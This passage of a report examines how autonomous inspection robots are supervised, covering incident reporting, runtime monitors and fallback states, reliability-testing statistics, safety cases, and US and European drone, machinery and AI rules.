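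Ottermo and colleagues found no standard reporting system that would let companies share what they learned. Companies also had no established internal rules for which incidents and near misses to report, or how to report them. So if a driller took over from an automated system and prevented an accident, the event could go unrecorded, even though Norwegian regulations require companies to collect data important to safety. The researchers were particularly concerned about these takeovers and about small deviations that nobody follows up.

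People in the industry reasonably objected to more reporting because drillers already have a complex job, and writing up many minor deviations could distract them from a serious one. Ottermo and colleagues therefore favoured automatic reporting and filtering, standard categories for incidents, and more sharing between companies.

Their study covered drilling when few rigs had automated systems, and practice may have improved since. But the same pressures apply to someone supervising a robot, who has little reason to write a report after steering it around a toolbox. Automatic recording should be easier for robots because every remote command already passes through software, so the supervisor would only need to add the reason.

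Operators do not always report accidents, even when the law requires it. The day before the Goodwood accident, the team's other Airspeeder lost power and landed hard because of a faulty battery cable. The operator was required to report this to the authorities but did not. It moved the electronics from the damaged drone into the one that flew away the next day.

### Why accident rates do not settle the argument

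Comparing the accident rates of supervised and unsupervised robots would help an owner find out whether supervision prevents accidents, but calculating those rates requires the number of missions, which is often missing. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) noted that the exact number of US drone delivery flights was undisclosed, and that past federal approvals allowed perhaps 500 a day. Slashdot reports that Amazon alone was making nearly 6,000 flights a day by November 2026. Three collisions in a year would mean one per 61,000 flights at 500 flights a day, but one per 730,000 at 6,000 a day.

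The number of accidents is uncertain too. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it. Commercial UAV News reports that the NTSB's drone reports are public but usually brief, while the FAA's more detailed reports are private. British records can be just as brief. Aviation Safety Network's *Wirestrike Incident DJI Matrice 300 RTK unregistered, Sunday 5 June 2022* gives the one-sentence official account of a drone that struck a turbine at an offshore wind farm. The account does not state the cause or whether a pilot or a program was flying the drone.

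Even complete counts of missions and accidents would not show what the supervisors contributed. The two invented fleets below have the same accident rate:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised missions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous faults | 10 | 2 |
| Faults that supervisors corrected in time | 8 | 0 |
| Accidents | 2 | 2 |
| Expected accidents without supervisors | 10 | 2 |

Removing the supervisors would cause eight more accidents in fleet A and none in fleet B. The owner could only find out which fleet they have from a record of near misses and interventions. That record should also include interventions that made things worse, like the restart in Northumberland.

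Comparing the accident rates of supervised and unsupervised robots could mislead, because owners tend to supervise the most dangerous work most closely. If people watch every flight beside a turbine blade but leave robots alone over open seabed, the supervised robots may well have more accidents even though the supervisors prevent many. A fair comparison would need the same type of robot doing the same task in similar conditions, with and without a supervisor.

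## What could take the supervisor's place, and how would it be proved safe?

Software and simple hardware can already do much of what a supervisor does to keep a robot from hitting something or running out of power. They are much weaker at recognising situations nobody planned for. Showing that a robot is safe without a supervisor can take tens of thousands of missions, and a software update or a move to a new site can make much of that evidence obsolete.

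| What the supervisor does | Technical substitute | What the substitute can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot before it does harm | A monitor that overrides the controller, a geofence, obstacle avoidance, a cut-off | Anything its sensors don't detect |
| Spots faults | Self-diagnosis during the mission | Faults that the designers left out |
| Refuses a bad mission | An automatic check of the plan | A workable plan to inspect the wrong thing |
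| Handles surprises | A safe state and a call for help | A surprise that looks normal to the robot |

These substitutes mostly cover the robot's movement. A monitor can detect when a drone is too close to a blade because distance is easy to measure and limit, but no comparable limit would let it detect that a program has overlooked a crack.

### How a monitor overrides a controller

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system detected that the F-16 was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. The instructor had noticed the danger in time but could not control the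 student's aircraft.

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance, and it can supervise software as well as a pilot. One common design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a capable controller that is too complicated to verify with a simple backup that engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor chooses between them many times a second:

1. It reads the robot's position and speed, and the controller's next command.
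2. It predicts what would happen if the robot followed that command for a moment and then switched to the backup manoeuvre, such as braking.
3. If the robot would still reach a safe place without crossing a limit, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, it blocks the command and the backup takes over.
5. It returns control once the robot is safe again, or once some further condition holds, such as a person's permission.

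The prediction matters because failure can become unavoidable before a robot breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, too close to stop in time. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a drone 3 metres from a wall could approach it at up to 4.5 m/s with a monitor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, compared with about 1.4 m/s with a remote supervisor.

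In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested such a monitor on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor ran on the same computer board as the network, but in an isolated section without internet access. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was fairly near and at 1 m/s when it was nearer, and stopped the rover at the closest range. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

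When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to simulate a cyberattack. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. But the team had to find the right distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, and a wet steel deck would need new measurements. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

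A less intrusive kind of monitor adjusts commands instead of replacing them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on September 2024 tests of one in a modified F-16, whose pilot deliberately tried to break the limits it had to enforce. The monitor mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre and gave the backup more weight as the aircraft approached a limit. In 14 test scenarios, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and permitted airspace.

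The load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. A larger safety margin would fix this. However, any monitor's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, and the air beside a turbine tower is hard to model.

A monitor can also protect a robot from its supervisor's unsafe commands. In the Northumberland accident, the pilot's command to resume sent a drone backwards into a turbine blade. A monitor that could detect objects behind the drone and predict the blade's movement might have blocked that command.

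Because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time developers retrain the controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the controller itself must still deserve some confidence. If the monitor stops a drone every few metres, the drone may be safe but will complete little of its inspection.

### Geofences, cut-offs and obstacle avoidance

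A geofence is a boundary that the robot's software prevents it from crossing. It relies on the robot's position estimate, so the robot has to start braking early enough to allow for position error as well as stopping distance. If a drone's position could be wrong by 2 metres and it needs 1.5 metres to stop, it should start braking at least 3.5 metres from the boundary. Under a bridge, where the position error may grow during the flight, a fixed margin could become too small without anyone noticing.

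A geofence along the shore might have kept the Hinkley Point drone away from the construction site. Geofencing would not have protected the two delivery drones in Arizona, because the crane they hit stood on their permitted route. Obstacle avoidance has to handle anything missing from the map, but the Arizona drones crashed despite having equipment for that.

An independent cut-off is for cases where the main computer has failed. The runaway drone at Goodwood shows that a cut-off needs a link that has been tested at full range and a design that stops the machine if the cut-off loses its own power or signal. Cutting a drone's power makes it fall, so the cut-off is useful only if the ground below is clear.

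Separate hardware doesn't guarantee independence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to the same design faults, and that different algorithms or sensors reduce the overlap. Nesti and colleagues' rover had separate software for its monitor and its neural network, but both relied on the same laser scanner to detect obstacles, so both could have missed a glass door.

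### When stopping is not safe

A robot's backup manoeuvre has to end somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep circling. Inspection robots vary in a similar way:

| Robot | Problem with simply stopping | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot on a deck | It may block an escape route | Step aside, then stand still |
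| Drone beside a blade | Hovering drains the battery, and a gust may push it into the blade | Back away, then return or land on clear ground |
| Untethered underwater vehicle | It drifts if its thrusters stop | Hold position, return to its dock, or surface in open water |
| Underwater vehicle turning a valve | The valve may be half open, with the vehicle still attached | Finish or reverse the turn, let go, then back away |

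The valve is the hardest case. A current of 0.8 m/s, the highest that Günzel and colleagues measured at their Norwegian site, would exert a force of roughly 330 newtons (about the weight of a 33 kg object) on a vehicle with a frontal area of 1 square metre and a drag coefficient of 1. If the thrusters stop while the arm keeps its grip, the arm and valve have to take that load. Letting go would free the vehicle but leave the valve in its current position.

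The less dangerous outcome depends on what flows through the pipe, so an engineer who knows the plant has to choose the safe state for each step of the task before the vehicle leaves. The temporary safe state that researchers have proposed for handovers during drilling requires the same kind of choice.

### A robot that checks its own health

In 2021 researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh tested whether a robot could judge its own faults well enough to decide whether to carry on. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* describes the demonstration, held at an onshore training facility arranged to resemble an offshore substation. A wheeled robot with two arms drove through narrow gaps between pipes and equipment, scanned two places with radar and headed back to its base.

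The robot's software contained a model of its critical parts, their possible states and how trouble in one part could affect another. This let it infer a possible problem even in a part without a sensor, such as a wheel, from the behaviour of connected parts. Each problem had a warning threshold and a more serious fault threshold. On the way back, the researchers used extra code to simulate three problems:

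| Simulated problem | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Motor getting hotter | Warned the operator and continued |
| Computer running short of capacity | Warned the operator and continued |
| Battery too low | Stopped and waited for a person to recover it |

The operator could have ended the mission at any warning. The researchers also describe two scenarios in which the robot completed its mission, one without faults and one with warnings only.

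This division of work is sensible because the operator hears about the motor temperature only when it matters. But the researchers chose the faults and built the software to detect them, and they did not measure how often the robot would miss a real fault or stop for no reason. On an unstaffed platform, recovering a stopped robot could also require a boat trip, so the robot would need to predict a low battery early enough to return to its dock.

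The method also means that people make some judgements before the mission instead of during it. The researchers acknowledge that if an operator sets the wrong fault thresholds, the robot could carry on to its own detriment. *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleets for Scalable Resilient Cyber Physical Systems* (Mitchell, 2024) later extended the approach to teams of robots, which still report to a person.

A robot can also recalculate its chances of success as it works. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) describes an underwater vehicle cleaning chains at an offshore wind turbine. Before each attempt, its software estimates a range for how reliable a given way of working is and compares that range with a threshold of 0.95. In one example, the first three attempts at a chain meet the threshold but the fourth does not, so the software rules that option out.

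Similar checks can reject a bad mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes software that tests whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For an inspection robot, such a check could catch a route that leaves too little battery for the return. But it would approve a trip to the wrong pump if the robot had enough battery and the route avoided restricted areas.

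Automated supervision is still weakest when something unexpected happens. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that good design, testing or verification alone can't guarantee that a learning system will meet only situations its developers anticipated, so it recommends runtime monitors. But people also choose the monitor's limits in advance. A monitor that tracks distance, speed and battery charge will stop a robot from hitting a fallen beam, but it won't recognise that the beam has fallen from the structure above.

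### Building the safety case

Anyone who wants to remove the supervisor has to assemble these protections into a safety case. The case starts with a claim about a particular robot, task and place, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation from the certifier DNV, Hafver (2025) adds that the argument should state its assumptions and reasoning as well as its evidence.

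Suppose the main claim is that a walking robot can make its nightly round of one platform deck with nobody watching. Part of the argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It will not ignite gas | Explosion-protection certificate | Its casing is undamaged |
| It stops before hitting anything | Obstacle trials on that deck, dry and wet | Its feet grip as well as they did in the trials |
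| It notices serious faults | Tests with simulated and real faults | The tests included the faults that matter |
| Someone can retrieve it | A recovery drill | A boat and crew are available |

An owner who has the assumptions in writing knows what to keep checking. If the robot's feet wear smooth, for example, the obstacle trials no longer support the claim.

In September 2024 six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power, shipping and aviation, discussed what evidence they would expect for autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they wanted evidence covering fallback modes as well as normal operation, and tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI. They also asked for simulated and physical tests, starting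 in restricted surroundings, and for evidence that the robot can recover from malfunctions. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's function.

They also expected proof that human operators can intervene when needed, but the workshop concluded that a case for an autonomous robot has to account for the absence of human oversight. Both requirements make sense if a person is on call without watching the robot, but a robot that is out of contact underwater can't meet the first.

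Published standards cover different parts of the safety argument. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, applies most naturally to the monitor, the cut-off and other protective devices. UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, note that both standards encourage using operating experience as evidence.

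The University of York developed a method called AMLAS for showing that the learned parts are safe. Each stage, such as managing the training data or verifying the model, produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a check fails, developers may have to return to an earlier stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error.

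DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) covers the AI together with the equipment and people around it, and sets requirements for how a company gathers evidence and argues from it. DNV (2026) has since stressed that a one-time check is not enough and that companies need to monitor the system and update their evidence throughout its life. DNV has also warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. This warning applies to software that keeps learning while it works, so an owner can avoid the problem by freezing the software between updates, though the site may still change.

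### Thirty thousand clean missions

The hardest evidence to obtain is a low failure rate. Suppose a robot has a probability *p* of a dangerous failure on each mission, and the missions are independent. The chance that it completes *n* missions without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If missions fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean missions in a row falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean missions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial.

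Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This doesn't mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 missions requires about 30,000 missions without a failure. At three missions a day, one robot would need 27 years to complete them, and a fleet of 50 would need 200 days.

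| Failure rate to rule out | Clean missions needed | One robot | Fifty robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 days | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 years | 20 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 27 years | 200 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 274 years | 5.5 years |

The robot on the Shell platform made between 100 and 360 rounds in six months. Even if none of them involved a dangerous failure, that would only support an upper bound on the dangerous failure rate of 3% per round if it made 100 rounds, or 0.8% if it made 360.

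One failure makes the test much longer. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 missions in total if there is one failure, and about 63,000 if there are two. The owner also has to define what counts as a failure before the test begins. A mission in which the supervisor stepped in can't count as failure-free unless there is good evidence that it would have ended safely anyway.

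Self-driving cars are much harder to prove safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their finding that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An inspection robot that works away from people can have a less demanding target, because its worst likely failure is a wrecked robot or damaged equipment.

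Testing the monitor separately is quicker than waiting for dangerous situations to arise on missions. If a robot gets into danger on at most 1 mission in 100, and its monitor fails in at most 1 of 100 such situations, dangerous failures should occur on at most about 1 mission in 10,000. Each 1-in-100 figure takes only about 300 failure-free trials to support, and engineers can stage the dangerous situations in a test hall. But the two rates can be multiplied only if the monitor works as well in real danger as in the staged trials. Thick fog, for example, might both cause the danger and blind the monitor.

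### Updates, new sites and shared faults

The calculation assumes that neither the robot nor its surroundings change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software as the claim covers. If a manufacturer updates fifty robots every month, each version completes about 4,500 missions, which can at best rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,500. Keeping the monitor unchanged helps if the monitor prevents most accidents, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a new controller may produce different failures for it to catch.

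Clean missions at one site are much weaker evidence of safety at another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, with an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their cautious calculation, 1,000 clean runs in winter replaced only about 120 in summer. More winter runs would add little, because they can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. A robot's record on a sheltered platform would be even weaker evidence of its safety on a more exposed one.

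Shared faults are a bigger problem for the fifty-robot shortcut. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about safeguards failing together in nuclear plants is software faults that every identical copy shares. The two delivery drones that stopped their own propellers over Oregon, four minutes apart, had such a fault.

Suppose a hidden software fault disables all fifty robots on the same day about once every nine years. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000 missions, but the fleet would have a 94% chance of completing its 200-day test without a failure, compared with only 5% if failures were independent. A clean record would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the fault exists. The test could also miss a whole winter, unlike a test of one robot over 27 years.

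In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when test results may not be independent, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few. One plausible reason is that a perfect record may only mean that all the missions were alike. Owners should therefore vary the weather, routes and obstacles in a trial instead of repeating the easiest mission thousands of times.

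### What simulation can add

Simulation is good at producing rare events. A developer can put a drone through thousands of simulated squalls overnight and repeat them after every software update. Developers can also test combinations of failures and hazards that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a motor failing beside a turning blade. However, a simulator includes only the hazards that somebody thought to model, so simulated missions cannot replace real ones one for one.

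They can justify some confidence before the real missions begin. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for combining that earlier confidence with a clean record. If an assessor already has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than a very low value *ε*, then after *n* clean missions the confidence that it is below *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose simulation and checks of the monitor make an assessor 80% confident that the robot fails no more than once in 100,000 missions. Reaching 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 17,300 clean missions. If the assessor starts at 90%, it takes about 8,300, or 55 days for fifty robots. (Here 95% is the assessor's degree of belief, so it means something different from the 95% in the 3/*n* rule.)

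The saving depends on whether the initial 80% or 90% confidence is justified. If the simulator leaves out a fault that all fifty robots share, the assessor will start out too confident, and missions without failures may not correct the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also reject extrapolating from a falling number of human takeovers to show that a robot is safe. A robot that needs less help each month is clearly becoming cheaper to supervise. But its takeovers may mostly involve misplaced toolboxes, so their decline is weak evidence of how often it would miss a gas leak.

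## What does the law require people to do?

Most laws that apply to inspection robots hold a person or company responsible for the robot. Many also require that someone be able to stop it, but few require anyone to watch it all the time. The rules depend heavily on whether the robot flies, walks or swims, and they cover its movement in far more detail than the software that analyzes its data.

### Drone pilots in the United States

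Part 107 is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) main rule for commercial drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Every flight needs a remote pilot in command, who has passed a knowledge test and is directly responsible for the flight. The drone may follow a programmed route as long as the pilot can redirect it, so the pilot is on the loop rather than in it. The pilot may take charge of only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight, alone or with an observer's help.

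A company that wants to do more can apply for a waiver. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page, the applicant identifies the rule and explains how the flight would stay safe without it. Percepto, which makes drones that are kept in a box at the site, obtained one of the broader waivers. According to DroneDJ's *Percepto bags unprecedented BVLOS drone waiver for US infrastructure sites* (2023), the company's autonomous drones may inspect infrastructure across the country beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), without equipment to detect other aircraft. At critical sites they must stay within 200 feet (61 metres) of the structures. Crewed aircraft rarely fly that close to a structure, so the risk of a mid-air collision is small, but the waiver does not reduce the risk of a drone hitting the structure.

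Shell has a waiver for its own offshore flights. Pallanich (2026) reports in *Shell Advances Drone Operations in the US Gulf* that Shell is the first operator in the region with FAA approval for "self-approved" BVLOS flights, which it demonstrated from its Mars platform. "Self-approved" presumably means that Shell can authorise each flight itself, within conditions the FAA has set.

### The proposed Part 108

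In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would replace waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) with permits and certificates for drones that fly largely by themselves. The rule would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) and flying up to 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

The proposal replaces the pilot with two jobs, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operations supervisor is responsible for the overall safety of the company's flights, including staff training. A flight coordinator oversees the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary to keep the flight safe. Neither needs an FAA pilot certificate.

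The coordinator would command the drone through its automation. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation that buttons, knobs and touchscreens may be used only for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. The rule would not permit designs that rely on a stick, a throttle or a hand controller with joysticks. Coordinators would need five hours' experience with the make and model in the past year, and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

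It is less clear whether every flight would need a coordinator. The FAA's summary lists the coordinator as one of two required positions for certified operators, but DroneXL reads the full proposal as requiring one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. On that reading, a drone could legally fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer designed it that way and the FAA accepted the design.

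The manufacturer's instructions would also state how many aircraft one coordinator may handle. A company could not give coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal conditions and emergencies, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Emergencies matter most because several drones may need help at once in bad weather. The FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case. Separately, a company that inspects under a permit would be limited to about 25 aircraft across its whole fleet, while a company with a certificate could have more.

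Under the proposal, a manufacturer would have to fly a design for 150 hours without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition before the FAA accepts it. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, this would give a 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures of one every 50 hours. That is weak evidence for a drone that may fly with little supervision, so most of the case for its safety would have to come from the design standards and from redundancy, including the backup power and propulsion the proposal requires.

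A special provision would help bridge inspectors by letting drones fly within 50 feet (15 metres) of bridges, power lines, substations, railway tracks and pipelines, with the owner's permission, without equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. DroneXL's list does not include wind turbines or oil platforms, although the same reasoning would apply to a drone that stays close to either.

Companies would have to report unplanned landings, lost links, loss of control and property damage above $500. These reports would give investigators much better data than they have now. However, the FAA's summary does not mention interventions that prevented an accident.

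### The dispute over manual control

The FAA argues that the drone industry has already come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction" for safe flight, partly because a drone has no one aboard who could take over. Part 107 manages risk by testing what the pilot knows and sets few requirements for the aircraft's reliability. Part 108 would put more of the burden on the aircraft and on the company that operates it, which the FAA describes as a shift of responsibility "from individuals to organizations".

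Industry groups and many operators objected that the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would effectively prohibit pilots from flying drones directly. They argued that this would remove a human safeguard and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots, according to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the public comments by the law firm DLA Piper. The training company Drone U recommends in *Part 108* that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions.

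The FAA's argument is stronger for imminent collisions, because a distant pilot is usually too slow to prevent them. For slower problems, a command to climb, turn away or return is often enough and is much harder to get wrong than flying by hand. A coordinator with five hours' experience would not be much better prepared to fly by hand than the novices in the virtual bridge inspections.

The objection is stronger when the automation itself fails. If a drone loses track of its position under a bridge, commanding it to move to a given point may be useless, but a skilled pilot watching the video could still back it out. A ban on joysticks would also stop coordinators from practising manual flight during routine work, so they would be out of practice even if they were allowed to take over in an emergency. A reasonable compromise would allow manual control at sites closed to the public, for pilots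 who practise regularly, with obstacle avoidance switched on.

In its safety framework for aircraft automation, the FAA argues that designers automate specific tasks rather than a whole aircraft, and that "autonomous aircraft" is too broad a term for setting requirements. A rule based on this principle could require automation for the flight to the bridge but let a pilot control the close-up inspection.

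The ban would affect a pilot in a distant control room more than a bridge inspector who stands beside the bridge, because Part 107 would still allow manual flight within sight. DroneXL reports that the FAA would stop granting BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and DLA Piper says the proposal has no clear route for companies that already hold a waiver.

Commenters also criticised the FAA for judging the risk on the ground mainly by population density. A fenced energy site near a town may have nobody under the drone, but the FAA would take little account of the fence under its proposal.

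More than half of the about 3,100 public comments on the proposal discussed the right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). The proposal would often give a drone priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. VAI, the helicopter industry's association, insists in *Part 108* that crewed aircraft should always have priority and that drones should carry equipment to avoid them. Offshore operators have a direct interest in the right-of-way rule because helicopters carry their crews.

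The FAA reopened comments on this subject for two weeks in January 2026. On 10 July, the final rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations, and it was still there on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA then missed Congress's deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text may differ considerably from the proposal, so nobody can yet plan an inspection around the details of Part 108.

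### The Skyways flight to a Shell platform

Until Part 108 takes effect, long drone flights in the United States need individual approval. On 9 November 2026 the FAA announced that the Texas company Skyways could fly its autonomous V2 drone from Gibson, Louisiana, to a Shell platform in the Gulf. The drone is to inspect a pipeline route on the way and simulate an equipment delivery at the platform, according to *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA called it the first authorised BVLOS operation to start on the US coast and extend over the Gulf, as Shell's 44 flights from Mars in April had started offshore.

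Skyways used a new procedure under Section 927 of a 2024 law. Applicants have to show that the flight would not reduce safety, or that it would be as safe as a flight under the rule they want to set aside. The FAA requires something close to a safety case, including a description of the operation, emergency procedures, a training programme, the aircraft's flight history and a risk analysis. The FAA (2026) applies the same safety standard as it does to older exemptions, but applicants no longer have to show that the flight would benefit the public as a whole.

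Flights more than 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast can qualify, so the procedure is useful for distant platforms and wind farms. However, the operator has to contact the FAA before applying.

Case-by-case approval suits a new kind of flight because the regulator can match the supervision to the aircraft and the route. It works badly for routine inspection because a company that has shown it can inspect one pipeline may have to assemble much of the evidence again for the next. Other companies also learn little from the approval unless the FAA publishes the conditions. The announcement did not give the flight's date or distance, and the FAA's acceptance of the plan does not show that the flight went well.

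### European drone rules

European Union drone law, which Norway also applies, regulates flights according to their risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no authorisation, but the drone must stay in sight and the pilot must be able to control it. Most inspections beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) fall in the "specific" category, where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

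The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. In outline, it works like this:

1. The operator describes the flight, the drone and the crew.
2. The drone's size and speed, and the number of people below, give a score for ground risk.
3. Precautions that reduce harm to people on the ground lower the score.
4. The chance of meeting a crewed aircraft gives a class for air risk.
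5. The two results together give an assurance level from I to VI.
6. The level determines how much evidence the authority expects about training, procedures, communication links and the drone's design.

For example, a drone 1 metre across, flying at up to 25 m/s, gets a ground score of 1 over an area the operator keeps clear of bystanders. If crewed aircraft almost never use the airspace, the assurance level is I, the lowest. Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone starts with a ground score of 5, which leads to level IV even in that airspace. An operator can therefore lower the score by putting up a fence or closing a road, as critics of Part 108 wanted.

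European law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The law does not prohibit such flights in the specific category. The operator must use written procedures to assign the pilot's duties to other people or systems, instead of naming a pilot for each flight. For example, somebody still has to check the weather and the airspace beforehand.

In principle, an operator in Europe can already get legal approval for a drone that nobody can control in flight. The operator would have to persuade an aviation authority, and would need much stronger evidence if the drone had no working stop command. Britain has left the EU system but uses a similar method, UK SORA, which its Civil Aviation Authority introduced in 2025.

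SORA covers harm to people and other aircraft. It doesn't assess whether the drone will damage the turbine it is inspecting or miss a crack in the blade.

### Walking robots and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies, and it has no special requirements for supervising autonomous mobile machines. The new regulation defines these as mobile machines with a mode in which they perform their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A robot that walks around a fixed platform on its own to inspect it fits the definition well.

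Where relevant, such a machine has to have a "supervisory function", which means remote surveillance that need not be permanent. The requirements are quite specific:

- The supervisor has to receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The machine has to alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.
- Through this function, the supervisor may only start or stop the machine or send it to a safe position and state.
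- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operating.
- The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

This is supervised autonomy with a person on the loop. The supervisor may look away and wait for an alert. The short list of commands resembles the one in Part 108. However, the regulation does not prohibit a separate manual mode, so a robot's maker can still provide a joystick for unusual tasks.

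The last requirement could cause trouble offshore, where a walking robot may lose contact with its supervisor in a radio dead spot behind a steel wall. Read strictly, the regulation would require the robot to stop there, even if the safest response is to walk back to where the signal was good. The words "where relevant" and the reference to a safe position leave some room for that response, but the manufacturer would have to justify it in the robot's risk assessment.

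The regulation binds manufacturers and sellers. It should ensure that an owner can supervise the robot, but whether anyone actually does depends on the employer's duties under workplace safety law and on the manufacturer's instructions.

The regulation excludes aircraft, seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, and machinery installed on board those vessels and units. A robot permanently installed on a floating drilling rig may therefore be exempt from rules that cover the same model on a fixed platform. Underwater vehicles are harder to classify, because the exclusion for transport on water doesn't obviously fit a machine that carries only sensors. If the supervision requirement did apply to an untethered underwater vehicle, an acoustic link could hardly give its supervisor the complete view that the regulation requires.

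### The AI Act's article on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

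These duties do not yet apply to inspection robots. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they would have applied from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2027 to AI in products such as machines. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. They also agreed to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the machinery rules, so Article 14 may never apply directly to a walking robot's safety functions.

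The Act similarly leaves AI in certified aircraft and many drones to aviation law, which the EU must bring into line with the Act's requirements over time.

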